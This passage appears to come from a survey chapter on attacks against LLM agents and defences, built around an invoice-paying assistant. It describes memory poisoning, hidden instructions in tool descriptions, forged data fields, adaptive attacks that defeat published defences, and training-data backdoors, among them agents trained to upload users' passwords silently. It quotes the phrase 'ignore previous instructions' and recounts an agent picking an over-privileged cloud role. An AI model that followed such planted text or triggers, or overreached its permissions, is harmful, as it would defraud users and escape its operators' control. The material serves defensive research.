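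In *MemMorph*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured which tool an agent chose. Each task offered a safe tool, such as one that inspects a server's logs, and a legitimate but risky one, such as one that shuts the server down. The attacker added a supposed fact, an incident report and a policy to a store of 300 records, all three favouring the risky tool. Across ten models and three sets of tasks, the agent chose the risky tool in 50.5% to 85.9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate, 85.9%, on one set of tasks and one of the lower rates, 53.8%, on another.

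In one test, using three records of the same kind instead of a fact, an incident and a policy reduced the attack's success rate from 78.6% to 59.4%, even though the search still returned at least one of the three in most tasks. Zhang and colleagues think the mixture is more persuasive because the records look like independent confirmation.

In the main test, the attacker could write directly to the store. Planting the same records through conversation instead lowered success by an average of 9.9%. The attacker also knew how the agent's memory software rewrites records before saving them, which is realistic for open-source software but less so for a private system. When the store grew to 2,000 records, the attack still worked 43.1% of the time. A separate language model that checked the records for suspicious entries cut success to 54.9%. Zhang and colleagues tested only single tool choices,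 so a later step or a human reviewer might catch some of the errors.

### Tracing a memory back to its source

Srivastava and He suggest that the agent digitally sign every record it creates from a completed task and ignore records without a valid signature. This would stop an attacker who writes to the store but lacks the signing key. It wouldn't help if the agent reads a malicious document, summarises it and signs the summary, because the signature would be genuine.

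Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, combine signatures with a record of what each memory came from. Their system, MemLineage, gives each source a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external). It also estimates how strongly each earlier record $p$ influenced a new record $c$, as a weight $w(p,c)$ between 0 and 1. The new record takes the worst level among the records whose influence exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

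$$\text{trust}(c)=\max_{p:\,w(p,c)>\tau}\text{trust}(p)$$

Suppose the assistant writes a note based on a supplier's PDF (level 3, weight 0.9) and a company policy (level 0, weight 0.5). Both weights exceed $\tau=0.3$, so both sources count and the note gets the higher level, 3. In a later session, the assistant can still use the note to answer a question, but ordinary code blocks a payment that relies on it. This extends the information-flow labels used by systems such as FIDES by keeping the label on the note after the session ends.

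Ouyang and Hou first tested MemLineage with scripted attacks, in which no real model made the decisions. Signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of attack, and MemLineage stopped all three. Signatures failed against an attack modelled on MemoryGraft because they assumed that the agent had signed the planted record. So the value of signatures depends largely on whether an attacker can get text through the agent's normal process for saving notes.

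The MemLineage defence was also tested on a small scale with real models, in trials where an outside document became a saved summary that could later trigger an email. Without the defence, GPT-5.3-Codex sent the email in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10, while GPT-5.2 never sent it. With the defence, no model sent it. However, 20 trials are too few to rule out a fairly high failure rate, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.3-Codex with the defence runs up to 16%.

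Writing and checking records adds little time. Writing a record took a median of 0.21 milliseconds, and checking and labelling eight retrieved records took 0.72. Ouyang and Hou put a typical call to a large model at 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. These figures exclude the use of a judge model to estimate the weights, which adds another model call each time the agent saves a record. The faster method, which uses no judge, gives a weight of 1 to every record that was in the agent's input, so it also treats notes that barely used the outside text as untrusted.

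Blocking too much is a bigger problem than delay. Ouyang and Hou scripted 13 legitimate actions for which the agent's input contained both trusted and untrusted text. Blocking every sensitive action in that situation stopped all 13. MemLineage completed nine by checking the source of each value separately, and it could replace an attacker's account number with one from a trusted bill.

Its protection depends on those records of influence being right. If the judge gives the supplier's PDF a weight of only 0.2, the PDF no longer counts and the note becomes trusted. Repeated summarising can have the same effect. If the weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each summary, the fifth is

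$$0.9\times 0.7^4\approx 0.22$$

which is also below the threshold. If the software fails to record the PDF as a source at all, the note counts as trusted by default.

Ouyang and Hou tested a stricter setting that refuses sensitive actions based on notes with no recorded source. This setting stopped the attack that relied on a missing source, but it also blocked a user's own saved reminder to send an email. They suggest asking the user to confirm such actions again, which would give the clerk at the invoice company one more request to approve.

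## Experiments on agents that use tools

A chatbot's wrong answer does no damage until somebody acts on it, but an agent with tools acts by itself, with the permissions of its user or company. Text hidden in an invoice can therefore cause the agent to transfer money.

Tools that are harmless individually can also do harm in sequence. Suppose the company adds a tool for emailing suppliers about missing invoice numbers. Searching the contracts and asking a supplier for a number are both safe, but an agent could look up one supplier's prices and then email them to a competing supplier, leaking them through two permitted calls. Checking each call in isolation could miss this, so the software has to track what the agent has already read, as FIDES and CaMeL do.

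### Descriptions, credentials and parameters

Some weaknesses are in the tools, not the model. Before an agent starts work, its software puts a short description of each tool into the model's input so that the model can choose which to use. Whoever supplies a tool usually writes its description and can hide instructions there. *SPA* (2026) notes that a crafted description can skew the agent's plan before any tool has returned a result. The control is to treat descriptions like third-party code, by installing tools only from a reviewed list and blocking any change to a description until someone has read it.

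Credentials are often too broad. Dehghantanha links over-broad access tokens to lateral movement, in which an attacker uses access to one system to get into others. Broad access can also cause problems without an attacker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which somebody asked the company's coding agent to set up read-only access to billing. The agent chose a role with full control of the cloud account, but an automated check stopped it. The usual control is to give each tool its own credential with only the permissions it needs. If the invoice assistant's contract search has a password that can only read the index, nobody can use that password to change a supplier's record.

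Parameters are the values that the model fills in when it calls a tool, such as an amount or a file name. If a tool pastes them straight into a command, a hostile value can change what the command does. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws that let an attacker run code, across 11 agent frameworks. Checking the format of each value prevents some of these attacks, but a well-formed value can still be the wrong one. *SPA* gives the example of a transfer whose destination is an attacker's bank account. The attacker doesn't need to plant an instruction, because the agent can follow the user's plan exactly and still copy the account number from a document. The best control is to leave such a parameter out where possible. The invoice assistant's payments already go to the account in the supplier's record, so the model doesn't fill in an account number when it schedules a payment.

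### How AgentDojo tests an agent

Researchers can use simulated settings to measure how often attacks like these work, so that nobody gets hurt. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has four such settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and online banking. Each has its own data, tools, user tasks and attacker goals. In the banking setting, one user task is to pay a bill stored in a text file, and one attacker goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

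AgentDojo pairs every user task in a setting with every attacker goal in the same setting. The banking setting has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144 cases, and the four settings together have 629. In each case, the software plants the attacker's text somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, such as an email or a web page, and runs the agent. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts and mailboxes to see what the agent did. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

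Two of the resulting scores matter most:

$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{\text{cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal}}{\text{all cases}}$$

$$\text{task completion under attack}=\frac{\text{cases in which the agent does the user's task and nothing harmful}}{\text{all cases}}$$

Suppose an agent faces 100 cases. In 20 it pays the thief, in 70 it pays the right bill and does nothing else, and in 10 it does neither. The attack success rate is 20% and task completion under attack is 70%. The last ten cases don't count as successful attacks, but they leave the company with ten unpaid bills. The two scores need to be read together, because an agent that refuses every request would have an attack success rate of 0% but would be useless.

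The original attack simply told the agent that it had to carry out an important extra task before the user's own. Small details made a large difference on GPT-4o. Addressing the model as Claude cut the attack success rate from 45.8% to 23.7%. In the Slack setting, where the attacker wrote much of the text that the tools returned, attacks worked 92% of the time. In the travel setting, attacks never got the agent to both book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal details to the attacker. The agent often did one of the two, but that counted as a failed attack.

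One defence, a tool filter, lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%. It has the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any outside text, and switches off the rest. An agent that only has to summarise emails then can't send any. But in 17% of the cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attacker's. An assistant that pays invoices has the same problem, because the tool it needs to pay a supplier could also send money to an attacker.

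### Moving the same text into a tool's description

Tests on AgentDojo usually plant the attacker's text in what a tool returns. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, put the same text in the tool's description instead. They ran 13 models through AgentDojo's four settings both ways and changed nothing else.

Gemini 3 Flash carried out the attacker's goal in 8.8% of cases when the attacker's text was in a tool's output, and in 74.6% when it was in the tool's description. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 54.9% to 6.8%. In 35 of the 78 pairs of models, the model that was safer against text in outputs was less safe against text in descriptions, so a company that chose between two models by testing only tool outputs could easily have picked the worse one for descriptions.

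For most models, though, testing only outputs didn't miss a large weakness. It understated a model's worse score by 9.1 percentage points on average, but the median was 1.4 points, and two models (Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4) accounted for much of the average. A model's results in three settings correctly predicted the riskier place in the fourth 76.9% of the time.

How well defences worked also depended on where the injected text was. Repeating the user's request after each tool result, or marking outside text as untrusted, worked much better against injected text in tool outputs than in tool descriptions. A tool filter that also took descriptions into account reduced both kinds of attack. For the invoice assistant, outputs are the greater concern because the company wrote the tools itself. That would change if somebody installed a connector from an outside developer.

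### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks can make a defence look much better than it is. For example, a filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" scores 100% if all the test emails contain it, and still lets a reworded attack through. Real defences are less crude, but their developers often train or tune them on known attacks, many of which researchers first wrote for older models. The test then measures how well the defence handles attacks similar to those, whereas a real attacker can study the finished defence and write a new attack.

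Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against this kind of attacker. Some defences targeted prompt injection and others targeted jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of a model. The automated attacks generated candidate texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the results, and used the best texts to write the next batch. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

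Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Two defences that rely on careful prompt wording had attack success rates as low as 1% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks and above 95% on adaptive ones. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Four separate filter models did little better, and the most resistant still let through 71% of attacks. Many of the successful texts didn't look like attacks. One presented the attacker's actions as steps the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task, so a defence that kept reminding the agent of that task didn't help.

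On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately favoured the attacker. They set no tight limit on computing power, and attackers facing a filter could see its confidence score after each attempt. A thief emailing the invoice assistant learns only whether the money arrives. The 90% figure is therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast for a particular company, and Nasr and colleagues say that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attackers. The 12 defences they tested didn't include systems like CaMeL, which restrict what the agent can do however the attacker words the text.

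An attacker could instead develop injections on a different model from the one they plan to attack. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that this doesn't always work. In their best method, one model writes injections, another scores how far the agent followed them, and the software refines the most promising ones. The method succeeded 45.2% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and about 5% of the time against GPT-5. Injections developed on the small open models didn't transfer to GPT-5. But anyone can pay for access to GPT-5 and develop injections on it directly, so poor transfer is an obstacle mainly when the attacker doesn't know which model a company uses.

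### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

The lowest attack success rates for working products come from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Anthropic published the results in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code, its coding agent. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action before it runs, and other software scans tool output for signs of injection.

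Trajectory Labs tested the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that were public on 17 July. It used 72 scenarios that it had withheld from Anthropic and ran each one 10 times. A successful attack would have led to fraud, stolen data or something else the user couldn't undo.

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% (none of 720 attempts) |
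| Anthropic's latest models, no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex in Auto-review mode | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex in Full Access mode | 19.03% |

Anthropic paid for the evaluation, chose to publish it, and used it to promote a product. Keeping the scenarios from Anthropic removes the most obvious way to cheat, but the company still chose what to compare and might not have published a bad result.

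The attacks were tuned against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the comparison. All the models therefore faced attacks designed for a different model, which is an easier test than facing adaptive attacks tuned to each one. It is hard to tell which company this favoured. Attacks tuned on one Claude model might work better on its successors than on a rival's model, but Anthropic may have trained the successors to resist whatever had fooled Opus 4.7. The attacks clearly weren't weak, because nearly one in five worked on GPT-5.6 Sol in Full Access mode.

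The OpenAI model did worse on browser tasks. For these tasks, Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, which left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% figure may be out of date.

The table gives little information about auto mode itself. If the 0.09% covers the same three Claude models, it amounts to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, and auto mode can't have prevented many more than that. Most of the resistance in this test seems to come from the models.

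### What zero in 720 can rule out

Zero successes don't prove that the true rate is zero. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no success in 720 attempts is $(1-p)^{720}$. Setting that to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/720}\approx 0.004$$

This is an upper limit of about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are not ten separate pieces of evidence. If a model recognises a particular fake web page as a scam, it will probably recognise it every time. If all ten runs of a scenario always end the same way, Trajectory Labs really made only 72 observations, and the limit is ten times higher:

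$$p=1-0.05^{1/72}\approx 0.04$$

The right limit for each model probably lies somewhere between 0.4% and 4%.

Small rates matter because an attacker can send a lot of emails. At 0.09% per attempt, the average for the models without permission checks, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is

$$1-(1-0.0009)^{1000}\approx 0.59$$

With a failure rate of 0.4%, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 emails would be about 98%. So zero failures in 720 trials is consistent with both a system that never fails and one that would almost certainly fail within 1,000 emails.

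Real attempts are less independent than this, and measurements on an older model show by how much. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a test by the security company Gray Swan found these rates for strong attacks:

| Attempts | Measured success | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

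The formula works fairly well for ten attempts but badly for 100. Some of the attacks probably had almost no chance of working however often the testers repeated them, while others worked within a few tries. So the 59% is likely too high for a thief who only sends variations on one idea.

These limits don't apply to kinds of attack that Trajectory Labs didn't try. About three weeks after the announcement, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, passed on a researcher's claim to have an attack on auto mode that works 80% of the time. Both results can be right, because the 720 attempts were a sample of one company's scenarios, which don't cover everything an attacker might think of.

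### System cards and an independent tracker

AI companies also publish injection results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 0% across 129 browser scenarios. By the same calculation as before, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3% if the scenarios are independent. In a broader test by Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

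OpenAI instead reports the share of attacks that fail. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives GPT-6 Sol's score as 99.99% for direct injection, where the attacker writes to the model itself, and 97.13% for indirect injection, where about 29 attacks in 1,000 worked. These figures don't justify ranking GPT-6 Sol below Opus 5, because the companies used different attacks and may count attempts differently. A success rate per attempt is never higher than the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts.

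Results for the same model also vary with the kind of work. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that none of 200 attack attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

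Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker that runs the same tests on many companies' models, and says it pays for these evaluations itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with Anthropic's models close behind. They succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download. The success rate against another open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64.7%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

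That difference could matter to the invoice company, which might well prefer an open model running on its own servers to keep its contracts in-house. It would then have to rely much more on spending limits and narrow permissions, because the model itself would resist very few attacks.

The standard tests are becoming too easy for the leading closed models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning that almost none of the attacks in them still work. OpenAI has therefore trained a model to invent new attacks.

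### Corrupting the facts an agent relies on

Nearly all of the attacks described so far give the agent an order. The attacks in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead forge the information that the agent uses to carry out its task, without changing the task.

A mail tool returns each email to the model as a record with separate fields for the sender, subject and body. The mail system fills in the sender, so the agent has some reason to trust it, while the body can contain anything. Punctuation such as quotation marks and brackets shows where each field ends. In agent data injection, the attacker writes punctuation in the body that imitates the end of one record and the start of another. An ordinary program would still read one email, but a language model may read two, the second with a sender the attacker chose.

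The imitation doesn't have to be exact. A program that reads structured data follows strict rules, so a developer can stop most forgeries by marking the attacker's quotation marks as plain text. Language models often accepted forgeries with marked quotation marks anyway, and in some tests even dollar signs worked in place of quotation marks. Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the forgeries succeeded 31% to 43% of the time in JSON, a common format for structured data, and 33% to 100% of the time in lists of web page elements.

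Suppose a thief sends the invoice assistant an email whose body imitates a second email, from a real supplier's address, with a new account number. The assistant might then propose the change and wrongly tell the clerk that the supplier had asked for it. The thief could also forge the result of a contract search that the assistant never ran. Choi and colleagues used a similar attack on three real coding agents, which approved harmful code after reading a forged record of its contents.

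They then added 108 of these attacks to AgentDojo and ran them on an agent using GPT-5.2, alongside 935 attacks that give orders. Orders worked 0.2% of the time and forged facts worked 49.1% of the time. Only CaMeL in strict mode stopped every forgery, while the other defences let between 22% and 50% of them succeed:

| Defence | Why forged facts get past it | Success of forged facts |
|---|---|---|
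| The model's own training | It teaches the model to separate orders from data, but not reliable data from unreliable data | 49.1% |
| A filter on incoming text | It looks for text that resembles an order | 50.0% |
| A check on the agent's actions | The actions still match what the user asked for | 45.4% |
| A plan fixed in advance | The plan stays the same, but the values in it are false | 40.7% |
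| Random tags on field names | A forged item can still be counted in a list or a total | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without its policies | The model that reads untrusted text extracts the wrong value | 25.0% |
| Rules on tool calls | The rules cover only some of the forged values | 22.2% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | Forged facts don't get past it | 0% |

The filter caught 326 of the 935 orders and none of the 108 forgeries. The check on actions sent 14 of the forgeries to a human reviewer but gave the right reason for only one of them, so even an alert reviewer would usually have checked for the wrong problem.

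Strict mode worked because it tracks where every value came from without relying on the model. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. Random tags work by adding a few characters to each field's name that an attacker writing an email in advance can't predict. With them, the agent still completed 83.3% of ordinary tasks.

The gap between 0.2% and 49.1% may be partly because the forgeries are new. The 935 orders are AgentDojo's well-known attacks, which developers have had two years to train against, while nobody had yet trained a model to resist the forgeries. Choi and colleagues suggest extending the training to cover forgeries. That would probably lower the 49.1% rate, but Nasr and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that it would stay low against an attacker who adapts. The agent test used only one model, from December 2025, and the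 attacker has to know how the agent formats its data. Choi told The Hacker News that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all confirmed that the attack is valid, and that the team had not heard of any fix.

For a narrow job like paying invoices, a company can avoid some of the drawbacks of strict tracking by using ordinary code, rather than the model, to record certain facts. The code can read the sender's address directly from the mail system and show it to the clerk alongside the assistant's proposal. It can also log which searches the assistant has run. A forged email can still mislead the model about the address and the searches, but it can't change what the code has recorded.

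## Experiments on training data and model files

Poisoned training data or a tampered model file can make a model misbehave even when every email and contract in its input is genuine. Different people have access to the pipeline at each stage.

| Stage | Who can write to it | What they could plant | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Anyone who can publish or edit a web page | Poisoned pages, images or comments | Hashes, delayed snapshots, a record of each page's source |
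| Filtering | The developer's staff, and indirectly anyone who writes text to suit the filters | Text that scores as good quality | Stricter rules for comments and other text from outsiders |
| Labelling | Staff and contractors | Wrong labels on examples that contain a trigger | A second person labels a sample |
| Pretraining | The developer's staff | A changed data mix or changed code | Access limits, and a hash of the data before the run |
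| Fine-tuning | Staff and suppliers of data | Examples that pair a trigger with a harmful action | Review, and a cap on examples from each source |
| User feedback | Anyone who can rate or correct an answer | Approval of bad answers | Limits per account, and a delay before training |
| Distribution | The publisher, the hosting site, and anyone who takes over their accounts | Code that runs on loading, swapped weights, a backdoored model | A safe file format, a signature, tests of the model |

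### Collection: expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identifies two ways an outsider could get poisoned data into a large dataset. Researchers had spent years studying what such data could do to a model without asking how an outsider would insert it.

Researchers named one such attack split-view poisoning. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When the registration of a listed domain expires, anyone can buy the domain and serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. At 2023 prices, $60 a year bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. An attack can succeed with far fewer images. When the researchers replaced 1,000 in their own copy of the dataset, the attack made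 the trained model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

They also bought some of the expired domains and logged the visitors, without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that somebody had already carried out this attack and found none.

The other route, frontrunning, applies to Wikipedia. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but training sets use periodic snapshots, and the snapshot software visited articles in a predictable order. An attacker could usually predict to within about half an hour when an article would be copied, and edit it just beforehand. The estimate that Zou and colleagues cited, that malicious edits could reach 6.5% of Wikipedia, is for this attack. Carlini and colleagues expected Wikipedia's editing limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below that figure.

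Six of the datasets later added hashes. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and changing the file almost certainly changes the hash. The most popular download tool gained an option to discard any image whose hash no longer matches. Discarding these images stops split-view poisoning but also loses a lot of good data. Of 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online and only 1.1 million still matched, because websites often resize or re-encode images. Three datasets that came out after the paper's first release had no hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed visiting articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot while trusted editors make corrections.

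Checking a hash requires a trustworthy original to compare against, and a crawl of the open web doesn't have one. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports finding pages from a pro-Kremlin propaganda network in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to build training data.

### Filtering: comments on other people's pages

An attacker doesn't need to own a website to get text into a crawl. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on somebody else's page would end up in training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. In a simulation, the software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters for layout, language and quality. The chance for a page picked at random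 is therefore

$$0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.0013$$

or about one page in 750.

The filters did little to single out the planted text. Pages with ordinary comments passed 7.2% of the time, only slightly more often than pages with planted ones. The filters score each page as a whole, so a well-written article helps a planted comment get through. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before filtering, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in.

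Some processing does remove poison. Text in automated adverts never reached the training data, because the extraction software doesn't pick it up. Some developers also have a model rewrite pages before training. Rewriting removed planted gibberish but kept about two-thirds of planted claims, such as the claim that one car brand is better than another. The researchers posted nothing on real sites, many of which may block automated comments, and tested only one developer's filters, so the true rate could be quite different.

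### Labelling: a trigger and a false label

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes how to poison the training labels for a model that detects prompt injections. The attacker copies some examples labelled as injections, adds a trigger phrase to the start of each copy, and labels the copies harmless. The originals stay in the training set with their correct labels, so the detector can still learn to catch injections that lack the phrase.

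A second person who reads one of the copies should see that its label is wrong, but somebody has to pick that copy for checking. Suppose 100 of 10,000 labels are false and a reviewer rechecks 200 at random. The chance of finding at least one false label is

$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 0.87$$

With only 20 false labels, it falls to about 0.33. So spot checks work well only if the attacker needs many examples.

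### Pretraining: 250 documents

Until recently, experiments on pretraining assumed that an attacker controlled some percentage of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. With three repeats and some variations in the amount of clean text, they trained 72 models in total.

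Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. The attack was meant to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce nonsense. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the larger model's training data.

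To see why this changes the threat model, let $T$ be the number of tokens in the training set and $\ell$ the average length of a poisoned document, which was 1,680 tokens in this experiment. An attacker who needs a share $p$ of the data has to plant

$$n=\frac{pT}{\ell}$$

documents. Earlier experiments often used a share of 0.1%.

| Training run | Tokens | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Documents needed if the count is fixed |
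|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | About 7,100 | 250 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | About 155,000 | 250 |
| A much larger run, untested | 10 trillion | About 6 million | 250, if the pattern continues |

If attackers need to plant a fixed share of the training data, a developer becomes safer by collecting more data, and the threat model can focus on attackers who control many websites. If they need a fixed number of documents, collecting more data doesn't help and gives them more places to plant those documents, so the threat model should include a lone attacker with an automated script. In both cases, a filter that catches 99% of planted documents multiplies the number an attacker must plant by 100. For the largest run in the table, the attacker would then need 600 million documents if the share is fixed and 25,000 if the number is fixed.

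At the rate that Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 comments into the training data. An attacker who skipped pages without comment sections would need to post only about 6,300 comments. But Graf and colleagues' planted comments were much shorter than the documents in the gibberish experiment, averaging fewer than 40 words, so 250 of them might not be enough.

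Diluting poisoned data with clean data does help protect a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model predicts clean text when a share $\varepsilon$ of its training data is corrupted. This degradation was roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^a$, with an exponent $a$ that varied with model size and training length. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore has to poison a substantial share of the data.

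Later training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested this with another harmless behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They planted it in a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and then continued training on clean text only. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they tested only three conditions, too few to explain the differences. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

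### From gibberish to a harmful command

A model that produces nonsense is a nuisance, but someone trying to steal data needs a model that does something specific and otherwise behaves normally. Anthropic, which took part in the experiment, limits its claim to simple, low-stakes backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could make a leading model steal data.

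Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. They then trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that runs commands on a computer. One trigger was a string of rare characters that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally in a user's request.

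The researchers ran each test prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the command at least once:

| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare characters as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A harmful backdoor can survive clean training. The most effective poison looked like ordinary documentation, such as a software update note that mentioned both the trigger and the command. Fake conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger were much less effective (3.2% for the file path on the largest model). A filter that searches for fake conversations would miss the more dangerous documents.

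But 0.1% of this training set was about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish experiment. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts with the rare characters on the 4-billion-parameter model. Success fell from 20.0% in the comparison run to 1.4% with 2,500 documents. That was a single training run, and they didn't try so few documents with the file path. They also kept the total amount of text the same, so the experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training set matters for harmful commands. Still, the result suggests that 250 documents would have little effect with this trigger.

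Persistence also depends on what the attacker plants. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that three of four attacks measurably survived later training when 0.1% of the pre-training data was poisoned, and that a simple attack, such as making the model produce gibberish, survived even at 0.001%. Graf and colleagues had less success planting a preference for one brand over another. At a 0.1% share, the poison raised the preference in their largest model by 19 percentage points before chat training but by only 2.6 points afterwards.

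In the brand experiment, larger models kept less of the poisoned behavior after chat training, while in the command experiment they kept more. One possible reason is that the brand preference had no trigger, so ordinary chat training could change it. The harmful command did have a trigger, and because the clean examples never contained it, training on them may not have corrected the behavior. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. All of these models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

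### Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples

Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, which uses much smaller datasets. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. The number of poisoned examples again determined whether the backdoor worked, even as the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test with an agent that carries out software tasks. They took ordinary conversations and made a poisoned copy of each, setting the system date in 2026 and adding one tool call in which the agent uploaded the user's passwords and keys. In the main experiment, the trained agents uploaded them in at least 99.6% of test conversations dated 2026 and never mentioned it to the user.

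They then varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples over 161 training runs:

- With fewer than 750 poisoned examples, the backdoor never took hold, even when they made up almost half of the data.
- From about 1,000 poisoned examples, it usually did.
- When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent often uploaded the passwords on other dates too, which would make the attack easier to notice.

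Near the threshold, the result depended largely on chance. Four runs with the same data had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7% but almost identical training scores, so an engineer who watched only those scores would have had no warning.

Clean examples may even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) tested a backdoor meant to make a model answer in German whenever the user's name was Michael. A 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model never did so after training on a fixed set of poisoned examples alone, but did so 98.7% of the time when the largest amount of clean data was added. The clean examples used other names or none, so the contrast probably helped the model connect the behaviour to the name. A company that tests a suspicious batch by training a model on that batch alone could wrongly conclude that the batch is harmless.

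### The invoice assistant's monthly retraining

The invoice company's training set comes from cases that staff have corrected, and every case begins with a supplier's email. Suppose a dishonest supplier wants the assistant to skip the contract check whenever an invoice contains a certain phrase. The supplier controls the phrase but not the assistant's action, so a case becomes a poisoned example only if the assistant skips the check, staff miss the omission, and staff correct something else in the same case.

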